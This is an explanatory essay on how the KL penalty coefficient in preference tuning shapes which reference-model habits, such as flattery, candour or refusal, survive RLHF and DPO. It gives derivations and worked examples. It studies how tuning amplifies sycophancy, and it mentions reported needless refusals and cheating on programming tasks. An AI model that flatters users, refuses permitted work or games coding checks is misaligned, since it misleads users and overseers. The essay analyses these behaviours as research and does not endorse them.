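# How regularization strength toward the reference model shapes which dispositions survive preference tuning

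## Preference tuning, reference models and the KL penalty

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. People or other models compare responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the kinds of response they prefer more likely. Most methods add a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier model, called the reference model, and engineers set the weight of that penalty with a coefficient, β. The smaller β is, the further the tuned model can move from the reference model toward whatever the comparisons favor, so the choice of β partly determines which of the reference model's habits remain after tuning.

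### From predicting text to following preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The probability of a whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions* set out. For any prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and it generates an answer by drawing one at random from that distribution. A model that answers politely nine times in ten has about 90% of its probability on polite responses.

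Pretraining fits this distribution to a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and produces the base model. The model is trained to imitate this text, including the insults, falsehoods and private details that internet text contains (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*). Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses, so that the model answers questions instead of continuing them. Preference tuning usually starts from the resulting model.

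OpenAI described the whole sequence for InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of its GPT-3 model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company hired about 40 contractors as labelers. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts with example responses. For the comparisons, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs. The last step needed no human labels. The model answered 31,000 further prompts, a learned scoring model graded the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) made the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable.

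### From comparisons to a reward

Comparisons are easier to collect than scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who brought this kind of training to language models, found that people had trouble giving consistent absolute ratings. To get from choices to a number that training can maximize, most recipes use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a reward r and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one response to the other:

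P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. The gap is the log odds that the higher-reward response is preferred.

The reward model is a network that learns these rewards. In the InstructGPT recipe, it began as a fine-tuned language model with its last layer removed, so that it could output one number per response instead of next-token probabilities. Training adjusts it until the formula gives high probability to the choices labelers made. The result is a proxy reward, an estimate of what people would prefer. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. OpenAI therefore shifted the rewards so that its human-written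 examples averaged zero.

The size of the reward gaps matters because the KL penalty, scaled by β, counteracts them. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and each labeler independently picked the favored response with probability p, the agreement rate would be p² + (1 − p)², which puts p near 0.84 and the reward gap near 1.6. Real pairs vary a great deal, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the gap between two ordinary responses is roughly one or two units.

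### Reward minus a penalty

Maximizing the reward alone would ruin the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best solution would then put all probability on the single highest-scoring response, and that this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

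average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each possible response, take the logarithm of its probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model. Then average these log ratios over the responses that the tuned model itself produces:

KL(tuned ‖ reference) = Σ tuned(y) × ln[tuned(y) / reference(y)]

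The sum runs over all responses y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise.

Take a user who shares a mediocre poem, and suppose that only two responses are possible, candid criticism and flattery. The reference model criticizes 80% of the time and flatters 20% of the time. If tuning brings the model to an even split, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.223 nats. Now let labelers prefer flattery 73% of the time, so that its reward is 1 and the reward of criticism is 0. The objective then takes these values for four candidate models:

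| Flattery in the tuned model | Divergence (nats) | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.223 | −0.223 | −0.022 |
| 20% (unchanged) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 50% | 0.223 | 0.277 | 0.478 |
| 99% | 1.540 | −0.550 | 0.836 |

At β = 1 the even split wins and near-total flattery does worse than no tuning at all. At β = 0.1 near-total flattery wins easily. Same labelers, same reference model. (The exact maximum has a simple form, the tilted distribution, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the total to one. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses that form to fit preference pairs without a separate reward model.)

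In the top row of the table, removing flattery altogether produces exactly as much divergence as raising it from 20% to 50%. The average runs over the tuned model's own responses, so a response that the tuned model never gives contributes nothing to the sum, and the divergence comes only from the extra probability that the remaining responses gain. If the two models were swapped in the formula, the divergence for a complete removal would be infinite. The penalty in preference tuning is therefore large when a model starts to produce what the reference model almost never would, and fairly small when it drops something the reference model did occasionally.

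There are too many possible responses to compute the KL divergence exactly, so engineers estimate it. They sample responses from the tuned model, compute each one's log probability under both models and average the differences. Small differences per token can add up to a large divergence. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful style, with 24 new tokens per passage, and aimed for a KL divergence of 10 nats. At that divergence, a typical continuation from the tuned model is about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the reference model, which is an average factor of only about 1.5 per token.

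### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty is older than preference tuning. In KL-control, a branch of control theory from the 2000s and early 2010s, a controller maximizes reward while staying close to some prior way of acting. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied this to networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on existing melodies, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following rules of music theory, with a frozen copy of the original network as the prior. They did the same for text strings that encode molecules. The rules were incomplete, since nobody can write down everything that makes a tune good, and the penalty was meant to preserve what the network had learned from data, and its variety, where the rules gave no guidance. *Sequence Tutor* divides the reward by a constant c, while later work multiplies the penalty by β, but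 both constants set how much the penalty counts relative to the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for using the penalty on language. First, it keeps some randomness in the output. Second, it keeps the model close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Third, in their style tasks, labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. For InstructGPT, OpenAI mainly gave the second reason, protection against over-optimization, in which the proxy reward rises while real quality falls.

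The penalty's role has since narrowed. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large models from 2026, have no KL penalty toward a reference model. Unlike in preference tuning, much of the reward in this training comes from automatic checks, such as whether an answer is correct, and Lambert notes that such rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than learned ones. The older argument for the penalty still applies when the reward is a model of human preferences.

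### The coefficient, the divergence and the reference

The coefficient β, the divergence that a training run reaches, and the choice of reference model can vary separately, but discussions of "strong" or "weak" regularization often conflate them.

β is a price per nat, and a price does not fix how much a run spends. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a divergence and let β follow: when the measured value was above target, a controller raised β by up to 2% per step, and when it was below, the controller lowered β. The divergence that a run may use, or does use, is its divergence budget. Length of training affects it too, because a run can stop well short of its optimum. Even β = 0 does not mean unlimited drift in practice. Lambert shows a run of about a million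 episodes with no penalty, on rewards from automatic checks, in which the divergence rises for a while and then wanders.

A value of β does not carry over from one project to another, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times as large, β = 0.1 would act as β = 0.01 had before. The quality of the reward model also matters. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), overall performance dropped sharply at low β with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, while a 70-billion-parameter one was more robust and did better at a smaller β.

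The divergence is the better measure of how far a model has moved, but it doesn't show the direction. In the poem example, a model that flatters half the time and one that never flatters both have a divergence of 0.223 nats.

Studies differ in which model they measure distance from. Korbak and colleagues describe the reference as a pretrained model. OpenAI measured InstructGPT's distance from the supervised fine-tuned model rather than from GPT-3. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books, sharpened its distribution so that likely tokens became even more likely, and penalized distance from that altered model. Their summarization experiments suggest how much the starting point can matter. When reinforcement learning began from the pretrained model, the resulting model copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98%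 on news articles, compared with 6% and 30% when it began from a supervised fine-tuned model.

### Dispositions, and what "kept" means

Copying of that kind is a disposition, meaning a regularity in how a model responds across many prompts, measured as the frequency of a kind of response. Flattery, refusal and frequent use of bullet points are other examples. The definition doesn't assume anything about motives inside the model. Measuring a disposition requires a fixed set of prompts, several samples for each, and a rule for classifying the responses. All three must stay the same so that the frequencies before and after tuning are comparable.

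In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model's expressed opinions change during training. They took 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, drew five responses to each at many points during training, and had GPT-4o classify every response as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two team members checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%. The team ran supervised fine-tuning on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model with each of two datasets. With WildChat, which contains real chatbot conversations, the share of neutral responses about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions, the neutral share rose by one point and the supportive share by 15.

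If each of these two models became the reference for preference tuning with a very large β, one would stay mostly neutral on immigration and the other more supportive. Neither would return to the opinions of the base model they share. "Kept from the reference model" and "kept from the base model" are therefore different claims, and one can be true when the other is false. The penalty applies in the same way to habits from recent fine-tuning and from pretraining, since both enter the formula only as probabilities under the reference model.

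A disposition can survive preference tuning because β is large or because the reward doesn't depend on it. When Bhatia and colleagues tuned their models on two standard preference datasets, opinions moved less than they had in supervised fine-tuning. They call the change minimal, which seems an understatement for some topics, since PPO raised supportive responses on climate change by 20 points. They attribute the limited change to the datasets, whose preferred and rejected responses differ mostly in style and length and seldom in opinion. They then built pairs with one response for a position and one against it. DPO on these pairs raised support on immigration by 53 points when the labels favored support. PPO on the same pairs moved it by two points at most, and the KL penalty seems responsible, because a smaller β allowed larger shifts.

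More recent evidence from much larger models is consistent with this picture. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. Rates of needless refusal, unsafe answers and cheating on programming tasks were very similar. The team had not expected this result and does not extend it to other model families. If the result holds elsewhere, many dispositions that people attribute to reinforcement learning are already present in the reference model. However, a comparison of endpoints cannot show whether a penalty preserved those dispositions or whether no reward ever discouraged them.

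## Why the tuned model can be read as a Bayesian posterior

To work out which dispositions a penalty preserves, one needs to know which model scores highest under the objective at a given β. For a single prompt there is an exact answer. The best model is the tilted distribution, which reweights the reference model's responses by their rewards:

tilted(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. The mathematics is sound, but whether the update should be called Bayesian is more debatable.

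### Deriving the tilted distribution

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that starts from the answer. Take any candidate model q and measure its KL divergence from the tilted distribution:

KL(q ‖ tilted) = Σ q(y) × ln[q(y) / tilted(y)]

Now substitute the formula for tilted(y). The logarithm splits into three parts, and the sum becomes

KL(q ‖ tilted) = KL(q ‖ reference) − (average reward)/β + ln Z

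Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

average reward − β × KL(q ‖ reference) = β ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ tilted)

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β ln Z is the same for every q, so a model scores higher exactly when its divergence from the tilted distribution is smaller. Divergence is zero only between identical distributions, so the tilted distribution is the only maximizer, with a score of β ln Z. Among networks that cannot represent the tilted distribution exactly, the best is the one with the smallest divergence from it.

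Fan (2026) derives the same result with calculus in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the total probability at one, gives ln[q(y)/reference(y)] = r(y)/β + constant. The objective is strictly concave, so this maximum is unique. Both proofs need a positive β and a finite Z, and Z is finite whenever the rewards have an upper bound.

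In the poem example, the reference model flatters 20% of the time, and flattery has a reward of 1 and criticism a reward of 0. At β = 1, the weights are 0.8 for criticism and 0.2 × e, or 0.544, for flattery. The optimal share of flattery is therefore 0.544/1.344, or 40.5%, which gives an objective of ln 1.344, or 0.295. The even split, the best of the four candidates tried earlier at β = 1, scored 0.277. The difference, just under 0.02, is the KL divergence of the even split from the tilted distribution.

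For any two responses, Z cancels and the update is a sum:

log odds after tuning = log odds under the reference + (reward gap)/β

β determines how much a given reward gap shifts the log odds between two responses. If their rewards are equal, their probability ratio stays the same as under the reference model for any β.

### Very large and very small β

As β goes to infinity, exp(r/β) goes to 1 for every response and the tilted distribution returns to the reference model. In the poem example, the probability of flattery is down to 21.6% at β = 10. As β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward. The probability of flattery reaches 97.4% at β = 0.2 and 99.98% at β = 0.1.

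When the reward is an automatic check that marks answers right or wrong, several outputs usually tie for the highest reward. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are correct. As β shrinks, the tilted distribution approaches 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 on the correct outputs and zero on the others. This limit is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the output being correct, so the correct outputs keep their relative probabilities.

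If β is exactly zero, every model that is always correct gets the same score, so the objective does not favor the conditioned reference model over one that repeats a single correct answer forever. In theory, an arbitrarily small penalty is enough to break the tie.

With right-or-wrong rewards, an engineer can also choose a target success rate and compute β from it, since 1/β equals the log odds of the target rate minus the log odds of the reference model's rate. The reference model in the five-output example is correct half the time, so a target of 95% correct requires β = 0.34, and 99% requires β = 0.22.

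### Prior, evidence and posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales. Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution this way, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence term. To interpret that term, they introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether a response is "optimal" and define the probability that it is optimal as exp(r), assuming β = 1 and rewards that are never positive. For example, if r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then exp(r) is that probability, and the posterior is the reference model's distribution over texts given that they are inoffensive.

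We can carry out this update without training. In the poem example, subtracting 1 from both rewards leaves the gap between them unchanged and gives flattery a reward of 0 and criticism a reward of −1. We then draw 100 responses from the reference model, keep every flattering one, and keep each critical one with probability exp(−1), or 37%. About 20 flattering and 29 critical responses remain. Flattery makes up 40.5% of them, which is exactly its share at the optimum for β = 1.

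Throwing away samples is expensive, and for long texts with demanding rewards almost nothing would survive. Statisticians who cannot compute a posterior often turn to variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the member closest to it. They do so by maximizing a lower bound on the log probability of the evidence. With β = 1, the identity above reads

objective = ln Z − KL(q ‖ posterior)

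and Z is the prior probability that a response counts as optimal. The objective can therefore never exceed ln Z, and it is the standard lower bound of variational inference. On this reading the KL penalty needs no separate excuse, because it is the term through which the prior enters. The result was not new to control theory. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole sequences of an agent's steps and traces it to earlier work on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem of estimating probabilities.

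In his thesis, Korbak describes alignment as a series of such updates, where each stage's posterior is the next stage's prior. If a second round of tuning takes the first round's result as its reference, the two exponents in the formula add. In the poem example, three rounds at β = 1, with the reference updated to the latest model each time, raise flattery from 20% to 83%, the same as a single round at β = 1/3. A large β in every round therefore doesn't limit the total distance from the original model.

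### Why reward alone collapses the distribution

Without a penalty, the top response (or a tied group) ends up with all the probability, because moving probability from any response to a better one always raises the average reward. Korbak and colleagues argue that better exploration during training wouldn't help, and they attribute the problem to a category mistake. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, which should choose the best action, but a language model is a generative model, which should cover a range of plausible texts.

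They also argue that KL-regularized training succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward. They point out that reward maximization degenerates without a target distribution, and that generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. This is decent evidence that a target distribution matters, but it doesn't show that every positive β preserves variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the average-reward term itself, which the KL penalty "merely opposes". *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that at common settings, such as a low β, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated. For example, if two responses are equally likely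 under the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the target at β = 0.01 makes the better one about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

### Choosing a target and reaching it

The most useful part of the Bayesian reading in practice may be the distinction Korbak and colleagues draw between choosing the distribution the model ought to have and getting a real network close to it. If a chatbot flatters too much, the target distribution might be bad because the reward or β was wrong, or the target might be good but training failed to reach it.

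The choice of target distribution is independent of the method used to reach it. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to define a target. For a chatbot that must never curse, engineers can instead set the probability of every response containing a curse to zero and rescale the rest, which keeps the remaining responses in their original proportions. They can reach the same target by reinforcement learning, by discarding samples, or by steering the choice of tokens during generation. In principle, a team could test a target by sampling before paying for a training run.

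Fan divides the work the same way but describes the second job as minimizing KL(tilted ‖ q), while the training objective minimizes KL(q ‖ tilted). Both have the same solution if the network can match the target. Otherwise the order matters because KL(tilted ‖ q) is large when q leaves out responses that the target contains, and KL(q ‖ tilted) is large when q produces responses that the target nearly excludes. Fan claims only that the objectives are equivalent and says that practical algorithms may not reach the optimum, which is itself a substantial problem.

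### The same target without a reward model

The formula also runs backwards, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds a training method on that. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β ln[tilted(y) / reference(y)] + β ln Z

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. When one substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model in training in place of the tilted distribution, the β ln Z terms cancel:

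P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[h(A) − h(B)])), where h(y) = β ln[tuned(y) / reference(y)]

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the labeler's actual choice, averaged over all preference pairs. Computing it requires only the probabilities that the tuned and reference models assign to the two responses in each pair. DPO does not train a reward model or sample responses during training.

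The quantity h(y) is the implicit reward. A response whose probability has doubled since the start of training has an implicit reward of β ln 2, or about 0.07 at β = 0.1, the usual setting in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Two rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same tilted distribution. The paper proves, under mild assumptions, that every group of rewards that are interchangeable in this way includes one of the form h, so using this form doesn't limit which preferences or tilted distributions can be represented.

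In the poem example, labelers prefer flattery 73% of the time. Before training, the tuned and reference models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the formula predicts a 50% preference. The loss is lowest when the prediction reaches 73%. This requires an implicit reward gap of 1, which shifts the log odds by 1/β. The probability of flattery is then 40.5% for β = 1 and 99.98% for β = 0.1, as before. The lowest loss is 0.58 in both cases. The model can fit the data equally well at any β, which only determines how far the model moves from the reference to match the same preference.

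DPO therefore has the same target posterior as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, provided that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the network is flexible enough, and the preference pairs cover the responses that matter. The last condition is demanding because the loss contains no divergence term, and a finite set of pairs only weakly constrains the probabilities of other responses.

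### Whether the reward is evidence

An ordinary Bayesian update starts from an observation. For example, a doctor sees a test result and asks how probable it would be under each diagnosis. In preference tuning, the hypotheses are responses, and the update conditions on the response being optimal, which is an assumption of the training rather than something anyone has observed.

The labelers' comparisons are observations, but they are used to estimate the reward. Bayesian inference from those comparisons would give a distribution over reward functions, not over responses, and more comparisons would narrow that distribution. In the tilted distribution, doubling the number of comparisons makes the estimated rewards more accurate but gives them no extra weight against the reference model.

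Using the exponential of the reward as the likelihood is also a choice. Suppose we instead condition the reference model on an event that could really happen, such as a labeler preferring its response to a fixed piece of candid criticism. Flattery wins 73% of these comparisons and another piece of criticism wins 50%, so Bayes' rule gives flattery a probability of 27%. The tilted distribution at β = 1 gives it 40.5%. The two agree only if the fixed criticism is so good that both kinds of response almost always lose to it.

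The analogy is exact in Korbak and colleagues' illustration, where the reward is the log probability of a label such as "inoffensive" and β is 1. In other cases, Fan's terms seem more accurate. Fan calls the result a "generalized Bayes update" and exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood". These terms describe updates that use a score in place of the probability of an observation.

### What kind of quantity β is

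The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for noise in the labelers' choices, so β is not a noise level that someone could measure from the labelers. If they choose flattery 73% of the time, the model fits a reward gap of 1, and more consistent labelers would produce a larger gap. Setting β to 1 uses that gap unchanged. At β = 0.1, the evidence term becomes exp(r) to the tenth power, as if ten independent observations had each provided the same evidence.

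Korbak and colleagues call β a temperature, which is algebraically correct, since the same formula in physics gives the probabilities of a system's states at a given temperature. But a physicist can measure temperature, while engineers choose β by trying values or, as in the work of Ziegler and colleagues, let a controller change it during the run to reach a chosen divergence. No one would adjust a noise level to get a desired posterior. The theory predicts the form of the update at each β but not which β is correct, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance for such settings. β is best understood as a decision about how far to trust the reward relative to the reference model.

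They also note that the Bayesian account did not explain a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence over a training run. The tilted distribution does give such a relation when the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is s, tilting raises the average reward by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s × √(2 × KL). But this describes a series of fully trained models at different values of β. Bai and colleagues followed single runs over time, and a half-trained model need not be the tilted distribution for any β.

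### A separate posterior for each prompt

Everything above applies to each prompt separately. The optimum for a question about poetry depends only on the rewards and reference probabilities for that question. *Direct Preference Optimization* derives the optimum for the prompts in the training data and leaves generalization to other prompts as an open question.

This differs from how people usually learn from evidence. Someone who hears a stranger flatter one bad poem forms a view of the stranger and expects flattery about the next poem too. The inference depends on something the two occasions share. Fan's account of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, also has a shared element. An unknown task links all the examples, so each one changes the predictions for the others. The account of KL-regularized training in the same work has no such shared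 element.

A disposition, however, is a regularity across many prompts. When a tuned model flatters users on subjects that no labeler judged, it does so because of how the network generalizes, which the tilted distribution doesn't describe. Several conditions could also fit the same training rewards, for instance that the writer is helpful or that the writer wants to seem helpful, and these would lead to different responses on new prompts. Korbak therefore separates the theorem that the optimum of the objective is a conditioned model from the stronger hypothesis that models trained in practice are best understood as conditioned models. He credits the hypothesis to Hubinger and colleagues (2023) and does not assert it himself.

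### Whether a distribution is worth preserving

In an online discussion of the 2022 paper, several researchers accepted the derivation but disagreed with its motive. They argued that a decision-making system should take the best available action, which isn't random, and that if people want ten varied answers, the reward should include variety. They saw staying near the distribution of internet text as a useful hack that keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing too fast for the reward model to handle. One participant added that a well-tuned PPO run can do without the penalty, since PPO already limits how much the model changes at each step.

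The replies were mainly about whether anyone will ever have a reward good enough to maximize outright. Korbak doubts it. In his thesis, he defends the human prior as a safety constraint, arguing that internet text contains a lot of information about what people value and that a model close to the distribution of that text is more likely to act in ways people can understand. He also concedes that the dispute depends on what a language model is for. Staying close to that distribution is the goal for a predictor or a source of knowledge, but it may be only a means to an end for an agent.

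The objection is strong for tasks with a checkable answer, where some recent recipes already drop the penalty. Even there, variety helps when a system gets several attempts. Dymetman cites recent studies in which training on automatic checks raised accuracy on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, sometimes below the base model's share. The objectors had already proposed rewarding each new attempt for succeeding where the earlier ones had failed.

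## Which base-model behaviours strong and weak regularization should keep

Comparing responses two at a time is enough to predict which habits survive tuning. The tilted distribution changes the log odds between any two responses by their reward gap divided by β (the ratio rule), regardless of how likely they were at the start or what other responses exist. A gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 1.2 at β = 1, by 7.4 at β = 0.1 and by about 490 million at β = 0.01. The base model's habits affect the starting odds only to the extent that supervised fine-tuning left them in the reference model.

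### Candor, flattery and hostility

Suppose that a user asks for comments on a poem and that the reference model gives candid criticism 20% of the time, flattery 70% and hostile remarks 10%. The rewards are 1.0 for candor, 0.8 for flattery and 0 for hostility. Labelers therefore prefer candor to flattery only 55% of the time and candor to hostility 73% of the time. The optimal shares are:

| β | Candid | Flattering | Hostile |
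|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| 10 | 20.5% | 70.3% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 25% | 71% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 56% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 32% | 0.002% |
| 0.05 | 94% | 6% | one in a billion |

At β = 1, tuning halves hostility and leaves flattery almost untouched, although labelers like candor better. The reference model flatters 3.5 times as often as it criticizes candidly, and a gap of 0.2 is too small to overcome that unless β is small too. When A earns more than B but is less likely under the reference model, the two become equally likely at

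β = [r(A) − r(B)] / ln[reference(B)/reference(A)]

For candor and flattery, this value of β is 0.2/ln 3.5, or about 0.16. A test that recorded only the most common kind of answer would show no effect of tuning until β fell below it.

DPO uses this rule in reverse, to infer rewards from probabilities, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states it in that form. If the odds of candor to flattery rise from 0.29 to 2.1 at β = 0.1, the implied reward gap is 0.2. If runs with the same reward but different values of β imply different gaps, at least one of them did not reach the optimum.

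### Habits that the reward ignores

Now suppose that 60% of the candid answers use British spelling and 40% American, and that labelers don't care which. The reward gap between two such answers is zero, so the split stays 60:40 at every β. Regularization strength therefore doesn't affect whether a neutral habit survives.

A neutral habit can still become more or less common overall if it tends to accompany something labelers care about. Suppose flattering answers use British spelling 30% of the time and candid ones 50%. Across all answers, the share of British spelling is 38% in the reference model and at β = 1, but it rises to 50% at β = 0.1 because candid answers now dominate. Counting only the candid answers would show that labelers hadn't favored British spelling, as an evaluator might otherwise conclude from the overall increase.

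Correct answers usually tie in this way when the reward is an automatic check. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen and colleagues, points out that lowering β therefore never makes an unusual correct answer more likely relative to a common one. Better exploration doesn't help either, because the problem lies in the target itself. The same result holds if the two models in the KL penalty are swapped, as some researchers do in the hope of keeping more variety.

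When rewards differ, a small β concentrates the optimal policy on the highest-reward responses. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the lower-reward one by about 2.6 × 10^43.

They also checked the swap point in a small simulation. Two good responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and their log probabilities under the reference policy were about −4.05 and −5.95, so the lower-rewarded response began almost seven times as likely. The formula predicts a swap at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and the trained policy changed its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. This confirms the arithmetic on a toy problem, but it isn't evidence that a large language model lands so close to its optimum.

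### Changing the reward to keep variety

For two good responses with different rewards and different starting probabilities, only one value of β makes them equally likely, and a third response would generally need another. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the reward instead. In their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), an engineer first chooses a threshold above which a response counts as good. The good response that is most likely under the reference model becomes the anchor, z. Every good response y then gets the reward

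new r(y) = r(z) + β ln[reference(z)/reference(y)]

and responses below the threshold keep the rewards they had. The bonus is larger for rarer responses and exactly cancels their lower starting probability, so all good responses end up equally likely. During training, the algorithm picks the anchor from each batch of samples, and where nobody knows the range of rewards in advance it can set the threshold at an upper percentile of the batch.

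In the poem example at β = 0.1, we can treat each kind of answer as a single response. With a threshold of 0.8, candor and flattery both count as good. Flattery is the anchor, the reward for candor becomes 0.925, and each ends up with 50%. With a threshold of 0.9, only candor counts as good, and the shares stay at 68% and 32%. The threshold now determines whether a small difference in reward matters. Choosing it is easy for right-or-wrong answers and much harder for preferences that come in degrees.

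The bonus can cancel the reference model only partly. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proves that adding a multiple of the reference log probability to the reward is equivalent to changing the reference model's temperature, which means raising its probabilities to a power and rescaling them. A power of one half would change the 60:40 split in spelling to 55:45. MARA in effect sets the power to zero for good responses.

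GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on three tasks. In the simplest, Qwen2.5-3B had to print either a 1 or a 2 in the right format, with the same reward for both. Under the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up printing only one number, usually the 1 that the model had favored from the start. With MARA, many runs printed both about equally often and still learned the format. The ratio rule predicts that the starting odds survive at the optimum, so unless those odds were extreme, the training process itself must have caused part of the collapse in the ordinary runs.

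The second task was open-ended chat with a learned reward, using Qwen3-1.7B. On new prompts, the score from a separate reward model rose from 1.17 before training to 1.28 with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and 1.45 with MARA. The standard algorithm produced an average of 3.88 functionally distinct answers and MARA produced 4.14, but the standard errors are about 0.25, so the difference could be noise. MARA with the swapped penalty did better on both measures (1.60 and 4.62). Neither version of MARA improved a measure of variety in meaning.

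In the third task, models proposed drug molecules. MARA found on average 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than a leading algorithm, though some of these gains are smaller than the variation between runs. The structural variety of the molecules was about the same.

### From single responses to overall frequencies

A disposition usually covers many responses with different rewards, so comparing two of them isn't enough to predict its frequency. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user's prompt conveys, but their theorem covers any bounded measure g of a response. For example, g can be 1 for a flattering response and 0 for any other. Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, and after conversion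 the theorem reads

average g after tuning − average g before = Cov[g, exp(r/β)] / average of exp(r/β)

The covariance and the average on the right are both over the reference model's responses. The proof starts from the average of g under the tilted distribution, which is the reference average of g × exp(r/β) divided by Z, where Z is the reference average of exp(r/β). If we subtract the reference average of g and put everything over Z, the numerator is the covariance.

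In the poem example at β = 1, Z is 2.20. The covariance is 0.017 for flattery and −0.120 for hostility, so flattery rises by 0.8 percentage points and hostility falls by 5.5.

If each response either shows a behavior or doesn't, and p is the behavior's share in the reference model, the theorem becomes

change in share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over responses that show the behavior and m₀ is the average over those that don't. Tuning amplifies the behavior exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. With strong regularization, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and it is enough to compare ordinary average rewards. With weak regularization, the best-rewarded responses in each group dominate the averages, and the direction of the change can reverse.

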